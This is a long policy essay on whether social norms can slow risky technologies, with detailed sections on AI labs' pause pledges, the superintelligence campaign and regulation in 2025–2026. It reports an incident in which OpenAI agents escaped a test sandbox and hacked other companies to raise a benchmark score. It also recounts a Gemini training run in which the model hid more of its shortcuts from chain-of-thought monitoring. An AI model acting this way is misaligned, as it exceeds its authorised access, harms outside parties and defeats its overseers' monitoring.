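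Anthropic's new policy still includes two conditional promises to delay. The first applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could greatly accelerate research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained this risk. Anthropic will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

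Anthropic decides for itself whether either condition holds, and admits that it will often lack the information to tell. Companies keep their strongest models private, so none of them can easily be sure it is ahead. Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a report on its models' risks every three to six months, reviewed by outsiders in some cases, and public safety goals on which it grades its own progress.

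Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believed the company had broken its commitments, and that some of them had concluded that no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything.

A pause by one company might achieve little, as Anthropic says, but this was equally true when it made the promise in September 2023. Rivals copied the promise, but that did not make them willing to pause. The pledge lasted 29 months and, as far as the public knows, never stopped a training run. Anthropic believes the policy made it prepare safeguards sooner than it might have otherwise, which would be a benefit even though the policy did not slow the company's models.

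### From the option to pause to a two-week wait

On 4 June 2026, just over three months after dropping its pledge, Anthropic said that everyone would be better off with "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work at the frontier, but it did not offer to slow down alone. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the company also disclosed that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of its code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors with little human oversight.

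The Internet Governance Project, a research group, objects to the statement on the grounds that the real obstacle to a pause is getting rival states to commit to it, not working out how to verify it, because each state would gain by defecting. The statement's timing also invited suspicion. Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public three days earlier, as The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* reported.

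OpenAI did briefly stop training that summer, after an accident. On 21 July it revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a security test. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause model training. But on 28 August the company began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one, according to Fortune (2026). A frontier laboratory can evidently stop training for at least a few weeks without collapsing, if an accident has just alarmed its own staff.

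A week after the disclosure, employees of several frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories, who included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they said that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. More than 1,200 people had signed by 29 July (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies.

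The heads of the leading companies went further on 12 September. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that they had to improve their models more slowly. He wrote that AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and that a more capable group of agents could cause a catastrophe if it misbehaved as OpenAI's had. He committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. He wanted democratic governments to help companies coordinate on speed, and then to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all publicly supported him within nine hours.

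This is the closest the industry has come to the sudden change of elite opinion that Hanson describes. But the executives could approve of an essay without committing to anything, and they had not agreed on what "slow" meant. David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they did not, people would know they only wanted regulations that favoured them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition made the risks worse but objected to letting the industry police itself, especially when Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares.

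On November 10, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic announced that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research. Under the February version of the policy, a model meets this threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic said it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A few days earlier, the independent evaluator METR had estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

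Under the policies in force before February, a company at this threshold would have had to have the required safeguards in place or stop. Under the February version, reaching the threshold mainly triggers work on security, closer monitoring of the company's own AI development and more outside review. The company delays only if one of the two conditions about competitors holds.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The company had also postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry and said Anthropic's own could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines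 plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

These measures are small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, used a forecasting model to estimate their effects. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. The six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue in the meantime. Lifland thinks this last figure is slightly too low, and all the estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about how AI research works. They still suggest that delaying one part of development can delay the result by much less.

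In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and concluded that Anthropic was offering to slow down to 85. Investors did not seem alarmed by the announcement. The company's shares rose by about 8% in early trading that day, although prices move for many reasons.

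### The critics and the company's case

Less than two weeks before that announcement, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories said Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop the promise to pause. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that safety researchers signed alongside people who want AI to advance faster. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The center counted over 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

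In September, a departing Anthropic researcher had made a similar accusation, saying the company was "gambling with our lives". Anthropic replied that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

Amodei (2026) makes the fullest case for Anthropic's approach in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, so a careful developer can make everyone safer by setting an example. He calls this a "race to the top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He thinks halting AI is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build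 it first and the world would lose great benefits. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

The spread of safety policies after 2023 is good evidence that companies copy one another in this way. But Amodei admits that a leading company pulls the others up more strongly and also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points to a related concession that the method still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. If so, Anthropic has less reason to race for first place. Mowshowitz also thinks that even the industry's best practices are far from adequate, in which case encouraging everyone to match them is a poor reason to speed up.

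Both sides might agree to judge Anthropic by how much it gives up when safety conflicts with keeping its lead. Amodei says it has sacrificed revenue or a large part of its commercial lead many times. Critics can answer that the promise that might have required the largest sacrifice never took effect, because the company removed it first. Anthropic's two-week wait and six-week postponement are more than any rival has announced in the same period, but they are too small to settle the argument.

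### Restraint that spread

Companies have been more willing to limit what people can do with a finished model. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less sure how much the model had improved at finding them.

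Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use on 9 June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The public had waited about two months. This arrangement has since become routine at Anthropic. In November it released one new model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards, while cybersecurity and biomedical organisations can apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2. According to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request.

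During those two months Anthropic gave up some sales but won much attention and the gratitude of the organisations it helped. Software companies gained time to fix their products, which was the purpose of the restriction. Anthropic's researchers could still use the model, so the restriction did not slow development of the next one. It may even have left them with more computing power, since fewer customers were using the model.

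The Chinese company Moonshot tried a different kind of restraint in October. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement and still released a model that was much better at hacking than its predecessor.

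Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November. Once anybody can download and alter a model, the company can no longer block dangerous requests, so leaving out dangerous knowledge is one of the few protections it has. Moonshot apparently lost little by its choice. On 3 December the model still led all others with public weights on a widely used index of overall ability, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). In September Berkowitz wrote that nobody in China was having second thoughts like those of the American companies. Moonshot's decision is a small exception, although it concerned misuse and not the speed of development.

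Another shared practice is to avoid penalising a model during training for writing that it plans to cheat. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for such plans. A penalised model might learn to cheat without writing its plans down. Researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere warned about this in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025).

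Google accidentally showed that the worry was justified when, during one training run, it let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

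This norm resembles Grace's example of not eating sand, because a developer that breaks it mostly harms itself by losing a way to catch its own model cheating. It does not slow capabilities, and companies have given up little by following it so far. But outsiders cannot easily see whether a company follows it, and a company can break it by accident, as Google did. The norm would be much harder to maintain if models could reason better or more efficiently without writing anything people can read.

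### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic also sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts the use of a supplier's products in defence work.

Courts have reached different conclusions about the two laws the government used. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked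 the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

There is a serious argument for the government's position. Voters can remove the officials who decide how an army uses its weapons, but not its suppliers, and commanders need to know that a system will work when they order it to. However, the majority's reasoning could apply to far more than these two uses. Companies need the same control over their models to block hacking requests or limit who has access, so a government that treats this control as a threat discourages the kind of restraint that has spread most easily.

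China strengthened a norm when it imprisoned He Jiankui, who had violated it. The Pentagon, by contrast, penalised Anthropic for refusing to drop its objections to only two uses of a model it was otherwise willing to supply, and any rival that accepts the government's terms can take the work. Reputation among scientists and other companies is a weak protection against such penalties, because the US government is both a large customer and the regulator of every American laboratory. A company that refused to build a stronger model that its government wanted could expect at least as much pressure.

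## The attempt to make superintelligence unacceptable, 2025 and 2026

AI companies have mostly argued about how fast to build stronger models and what safeguards to use. Since September 2025, a campaign led from outside the companies has tried to convince people that nobody should yet build superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans at almost all mental work.

The norm against building superintelligence is still at the emergence stage in Finnemore and Sikkink's account of how norms develop. Well-organised campaigners have won over many famous people, but neither the United States nor China, the two states whose cooperation matters most, has accepted it. A weaker norm has spread much further in the same period. Under it, developers should publish safety plans and let outsiders check them, but they may build whatever they like.

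### Two statements in the autumn of 2025

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* appeared on 22 September 2025, as world leaders gathered at the United Nations. It urges governments to agree on limits for AI by the end of 2026 and to enforce them. More than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, signed at first, according to The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025). The number of signatories has since passed 300.

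The call's organisers, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, chose not to endorse any particular red line and only gave examples, such as forbidding AI to control the launch of nuclear weapons or to pose as a human. This made the call easy to sign, even for people at the companies it would restrain. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security both signed it. One example would forbid AI that can significantly improve itself "without explicit human authorization". Even that rule might not slow anyone down, because a company that tells its AI to help build the next model has authorised the improvement.

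The organisers also cite the UN's 2005 declaration on human cloning, which they credit with establishing a global norm. But the norm was already eight years old by then, and the UN adopted the declaration after efforts to agree a treaty had failed. Cloning is therefore a better precedent for a norm without an agreement than for the agreement the organisers want.

Since the launch they have talked to diplomats from more than twenty countries and held six workshops. Participants in every workshop raised the same six dangers, including loss of control over AI and help with making weapons of mass destruction. But governments have not agreed on any new red lines, and the deadline is only weeks away. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026), a review of a book on AI governance, still calls the lack of red lines, especially for AI that nobody could control, the great gap in global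 rules.

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published the second statement, its Statement on Superintelligence, on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Its single sentence goes further than the first statement, calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

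Like the early norm on gene editing, the statement calls for a moratorium rather than a taboo. Its conditions are almost the same as those set at the 2015 gene-editing summit, and influential bodies began to loosen those conditions within two years. The signatories do not all agree on what they signed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

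People also condemned cloning for different reasons, but they all knew where the line was, and the line for superintelligence is much less clear. The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Developers cannot tell in advance which training run will produce such a system, and since AI already beats nearly everyone at some tasks, people would argue about which tasks count. A company could cross the line without knowing it, or deny having crossed it.

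### Who signed and who declined

*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's announcement, names supporters from many professions. The AI scientists include Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Other supporters include Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, who was the most senior officer in the American armed forces. Two evangelical leaders and an adviser to the pope signed, as did Richard Branson, Prince Harry, the actor Stephen Fry, and the right-wing American media figures Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. Most of the people named are American, some are from Britain, Canada, Ireland and Italy, and none is Chinese.

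More than 50,000 people signed the open letter soon after its launch, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described them as the broadest group ever to sign one about AI safety. The Future of Life Institute now counts about 134,000. Support from both the left and the right should make the norm less likely to collapse after an election. But hardly any of the well-known signatories could build superintelligence, so, unlike the biologists of 1974, they gave up little by opposing it.

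Most of the people who could build superintelligence did not sign. Gizmodo pointed out that the campaign quoted five prominent people who had not signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, Elon Musk, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser. Musk had signed the 2023 letter, as Futurism's *Steves Unite* noted.

Companies also say openly that they want to build superintelligence. R3 Bio immediately denied that its founder had pitched cloned human bodies when reporters found evidence of it, but Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a manifesto in July 2026 promoting superintelligence. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), it presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as a protection against control by a few companies and governments. Musk's company SpaceX has an AI subsidiary named SpaceX Super Intelligence.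 In September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as their term for all AI, although the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November that this did not change the legal definition. A campaign would struggle to stigmatize the word while the US government uses it as praise.

Companies do, however, excuse their speed by saying that they cannot slow down alone. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, this suggests that a norm against racing has begun to form. The norm against building superintelligence at all is weaker, because few developers seem to think they owe anyone an excuse for building it.

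### The pope's appeal

In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV issued his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, which is devoted to protecting the human person in the age of AI. On 30 October he spoke to AI researchers at the Vatican. *Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026) quotes his main points. The pope said people have a responsibility to "guide, change and, when necessary, reject" uses of AI. He thought a reliable system was worth more than an exceptionally powerful one whose consequences nobody could foresee or control, and he criticised people who see AI merely as a race. He also asked governments to move towards banning weapons that choose and kill their targets without human control.

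None of these points was a call to ban superintelligence, although Russell and Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, had addressed a private meeting at the Vatican earlier that day. In the pope's view, people already know many of the right principles but lack the institutions, particularly international ones, to put them into practice. This is in effect a criticism of relying on informal norms. He can still help to spread such a norm, because he reaches politicians and voters in Latin America, Africa and the Philippines who have never heard of the Future of Life Institute.

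### The lawsuit

On 12 November 2026, four American non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). The non-profits' case relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful or unfair business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint names five practices as unlawful, including developing superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves.

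Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes several incidents in which AI agents broke into other people's systems, including an Australian government health database. But much of its opening consists of warnings by the companies' own leaders. Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. In a document for investors, Anthropic said the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

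The plaintiffs will probably struggle to win a complete halt. No statute explicitly forbids building superintelligence, so they have to persuade a judge that existing laws do. Private plaintiffs under this law must also show that they lost money or property. Even so, the case could force companies to hand over internal documents about the dangers, which would make it harder for them to publicly defend racing.

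It could also make executives less honest. If courts treat a warning as a confession, company lawyers will advise against giving warnings. The norm against gene-editing babies failed in 2018 partly because people who knew what He Jiankui was planning kept quiet, and a norm on AI would depend even more on insiders speaking up.

### What the public thinks

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent surveys and finds more negative than positive views of AI in every one. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited, and 37% chose the answer in between.

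In an AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast" and 8% said too slow, according to Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). In a poll described in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good. A September poll by Quinnipiac University found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

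None of these questions was about a ban. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may want protection for jobs or children and have no opinion on superintelligence. People can also worry about AI and still want it, as the title of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) suggests. YouGov also found that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans, whose party currently holds the presidency.

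The Future of Life Institute did ask about superintelligence, in a poll it released with its statement. Sixty-four per cent of Americans agreed that nobody should develop it until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. This is the best evidence of public support for a ban, but it comes from an organisation campaigning for one, and many people will agree that almost anything dangerous should wait until it is safe. Tegmark overstated the results when he said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". Five per cent had supported the present lack of regulation, but the other 95% did not necessarily all oppose a race.

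Opinion on AI differs greatly between countries. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). In a 2026 survey of 32 countries by the polling company Ipsos, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America were more nervous. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that fear for the future tends to be greater in wealthy countries where many people use AI daily. Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West".

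The public and the powerful agreed about cloning, but the American public now seems more cautious about AI than the president and most investors are, so a consensus among elites would have to follow public opinion. Democrats who won control of Congress in November 2026 have stressed the need to regulate AI, Swenson reported. Voters may also slow AI unintentionally by opposing data centres, which developers need to train larger models. About two-thirds of the people in the ABC poll opposed building more of them in the United States. Local opposition similarly helped to make American nuclear reactors expensive.

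### What governments have agreed on

Three American states have passed similar laws on frontier AI in quick succession. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers only 72 hours to report, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to a November report by the news service The Paypers. Illinois's law takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in July that the Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

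The later laws added requirements to those in the earlier ones, as European countries did when they copied one another's environmental rules. But none of the three laws prohibits companies from training stronger models. They add paperwork, which costs these companies very little compared with training.

The federal government has chosen voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Reuters reported on 3 December that six of them, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The administration is due to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January. The accord is also a norm about checking, although the White House's involvement gives it more force than a promise between companies would have.

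Government review before release can delay a model. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before their release, and said it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare concluded that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. Outsiders cannot easily judge how it works because, according to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November.

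A 30-day government review does not slow development by 30 days, because a company can keep training its next model while the government examines the last one. The review may slow development slightly by delaying the revenue that pays for more computing power. Reporting and audits matter more for what they might make possible later. If auditors can see what a company is building, other people at least have a chance to object before it is finished.

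### The case for going faster

Trump favours rapid development to keep the United States ahead of China. This argument is serious because, if superintelligence gives whoever builds it a decisive military advantage, a country that refuses to build it is trusting its rivals to refuse too. Even people who want to slow AI development share the worry. Amodei signed the July petition for tools to slow AI one day after calling for tighter controls on the chips and techniques that help China develop powerful models. Willison quotes him warning that authoritarian governments might overtake the United States and build the stronger models.

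On 24 July, in the same week, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, got OpenAI and several others to sign a letter in favour of models with public weights. OpenAI then endorsed the petition, as Notebookcheck reported. A company can easily support both while nobody has to slow down, but the two positions would conflict in an actual slowdown, because a government could hardly stop people from improving a model they had already downloaded.

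Governments have already lost interest in AI safety once. After a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, several countries founded safety institutes. By 2025 the British and American institutes had new names, and the next big summit, in Paris, was about "AI action". Chesterman says many attendees thought it resembled a trade show. In an earlier essay, *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), he observed that most governments outside the European Union had avoided new AI laws for fear of losing a competitive advantage. He added that many people in developing countries worry less about the misuse of AI than about missing out on it.

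The European Union has the most extensive AI law of any large economy. It forbids certain uses, such as social scoring, and requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. But it does not ban building superintelligence, and European leaders now talk mostly about catching up. At a meeting in Dublin on 13 November 2026, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said Europe planned seven enormous computing centres at a cost of about €30 billion, according to Xinhua. She thought technological independence would require at least €500 billion. The union's envoy for industrial AI wants Europe to have 15% of the world's computing capacity by 2030, EUbusiness reported later that month.

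Investors have even less reason to welcome restraint. When technology shares fell sharply on 5 November, Reuters reported that investors were worried, among other things, that the Democrats' victory would slow data-centre construction. Investors also bought Anthropic's shares despite its warning about uninsurable harm. They resemble the investors behind the embryo-editing startups, but have far more money.

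### What China has said and done

Chinese leaders speak in favour of international rules. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, and the Red Lines organisers count him among the leaders who support binding international limits. They probably count too many leaders, because they also include the US vice president, JD Vance, who warned the Paris summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. China and the United States agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons, and the organisers report that Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed the need for guardrails at a summit in 2026.

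Meanwhile, in August 2025 China's government published a plan called "AI Plus" to spread AI through most of the economy by 2030. Neither China nor the United States has proposed a ban on superintelligence.

Several leading Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. Signatories of the Red Lines call include Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science; Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu; and Xue Lan and Yi Zeng, two prominent experts on AI governance. Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing in 2024 had jointly called for limits on AI that copies or improves itself without human oversight. Scientists on both sides can therefore at least describe the danger in the same terms, which is important for a norm that needs China.

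Chinese companies are divided. Z.ai, a leading developer formerly known as Zhipu, signed the Red Lines call as an organisation, which none of the largest American AI companies did. It has kept releasing stronger models, but the call included no request to stop. Two days after the call appeared, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a conference that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 and said it rivals the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

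China also began pre-release reviews of AI before the United States did. Since 2023, companies have had to register most public chatbots and submit them to a security assessment, largely to let the government control political content. Both governments can therefore keep a model off the market, but neither created this power to stop anyone from building a stronger one.

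## What the cases share and where they differ

Norms have held technologies back for anything from a few weeks to several decades. On the five questions, the cases compare as follows.

| Case | What people gave up | Who held back | What enforced it | How long it lasted | What broke or weakened it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproductive cloning | Very little | Everyone, including the few laboratories that could have tried since 2013 | Reputation, national laws, technical difficulty | Since 1997 | Nothing yet |
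| Heritable genome editing | Little, while embryo testing works for most couples | Many capable laboratories | Reputation, national laws, funding rules, patent licences | Since 2015 | One breach in 2018; now commercial pressure |
| Lockdowns | A great deal | Nearly every government, by acting | Fear of blame, emergency laws | One to three years | Fatigue, vaccines, milder variants |
| AstraZeneca vaccine | Some vaccinations | Most EU governments | Fear of blame | Days in most countries | The regulator's review |
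| COVID-19 challenge trials | Possibly many thousands of lives | Every government | Ethics committees, fear of blame | About a year | Britain went ahead in 2021 |
| Fission papers | Credit and funding | A few physicists in 1939, many more from 1940 | Personal appeals, then journal editors and the war | Weeks in 1939, years from 1940 | A French team published in 1939 |
| Recombinant DNA | Some months of research | The leading laboratories | Peers and public funders | Seven months, then ever looser rules | Reassuring evidence, commerce, foreign competition |
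| Mirror life | A scientific ambition | Nobody who could have built it yet | Reputation, funders | Since 2024 | Nothing yet |
| Nuclear power | Electricity worth billions of dollars a year | Many rich countries, but not China or Russia | Voters, regulators, lenders | Decades | Gas prices, climate policy, demand from data centres |
| GPT-2 | Little | OpenAI and a few others | Reputation | Nine months | Little sign of misuse, rival models |
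| Google's chatbots | A chance to be first | Google and, in part, Meta | Fear of bad publicity | Until early 2023 | ChatGPT's success |
| Promises to pause AI training | Nothing, because no promise took effect | Anthropic, then others with weaker promises | Each company's word | 29 months at Anthropic | Competition |
| Superintelligence | Nothing so far | Almost nobody able to build it | Open letters, public opinion | Since 2025 | It has not taken hold |

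No case combines a large sacrifice, restraint by everyone who could have gone ahead, and a long duration. The norm against cloning is universal and has lasted, but following it requires almost no sacrifice. Refusing nuclear power was expensive, but China and Russia kept building reactors. Lockdowns were expensive and nearly universal, but governments were protecting their own citizens, and most abandoned the lockdowns within two years. Slowing frontier AI would require a large sacrifice from every leading developer for as long as it takes to make the technology safer.

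Partial restraint may also be less useful for AI than for nuclear power. If half the world refuses nuclear power, there are fewer reactors, and the risk of an accident falls roughly in proportion. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* points out that a single powerful AI system might endanger everybody, in which case a norm as successful as the one against nuclear power would still not be enough.

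AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts a case as real restraint only if an actor might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms to other people. Cloning and mirror life mostly fail this test because they offered little value, and lockdowns fail it because they protected the people who ordered them. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists nuclear power, challenge trials and geoengineering (here, cooling the planet by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere) as cases the group has investigated. It estimates that geoengineering could be worth one to ten trillion dollars a year by mid-century.

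But that is the value to the world, and it is not clear who could have collected it. Pfizer, for instance, might have earned little more by finishing its vaccine two months sooner, because demand for vaccines was not changing that quickly. AI Impacts calls this the biggest reason to doubt that its three cases show strong resistance to temptation. An AI company should be able to capture the value much more easily, because it can sell access to its model. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) raises a further problem for every comparison. Few if any past technologies could have raised economic output tenfold, so there is hardly any record of governments trying to restrain one.

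### When breaking a norm pays

An actor who simply weighs costs against benefits will break a norm when

V > q(S + P)

Here V is the private gain from going ahead, q is the chance that others find out, S is the loss of standing if they do, and P is the legal penalty.

In a hypothetical case with illustrative figures, a fertility clinic could gain $5 million by selling edited embryos to a few rich customers, with an 80% chance of discovery. Discovery would cost it $10 million in lost patients and ruined careers, and another $5 million in legal penalties. The expected cost is 0.8 × $15 million, or $12 million, so the clinic holds back.

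If the clinic moves to a country with no relevant law and raises its money from investors who admire people who defy experts, P falls to zero and S to perhaps $4 million. The expected cost is then only $3.2 million, so the clinic goes ahead, even though editing is no safer and demand for it has not grown. This is why it matters that some embryo-editing startups have considered working in the United Arab Emirates or Honduras.

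For an AI laboratory, the numbers are much more lopsided. Suppose the leading companies are all holding back, and one of them could gain $50 billion by secretly training a stronger model. It has a 50% chance of being discovered, in which case it would lose $5 billion as staff and customers left. Suppose it would also pay a legal penalty of $1 million, the most that New York's new law allows for a first violation, although that law covers safety plans and incident reports and would not forbid the training. The expected cost is about $2.5 billion, a twentieth of the gain, and even certain discovery would only double it. At a 50% chance of discovery, the loss of staff and customers (S) and the legal penalty (P) would together have to exceed $100 billion to deter the company.

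If the gain were only $5 billion, certain discovery would be just about enough to deter the laboratory, so the result depends heavily on the size of the gain, which nobody knows. But it is hard to find plausible figures for which reputation alone would deter it. Most of the deterrence would have to come from P, which need not be a fine. The US government showed that it can impose a large penalty when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026.

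S can also be negative. OpenAI gained customers, investors and prestige when it released ChatGPT while Google held back. If breaking a norm makes an actor more popular, a higher chance of discovery makes defection more attractive, so transparency helps only when the people watching disapprove. He Jiankui presented his own results at a summit, which suggests he expected applause and misjudged S. Governments can also punish restraint itself, as the Pentagon did to Anthropic, which has the same effect as raising V.

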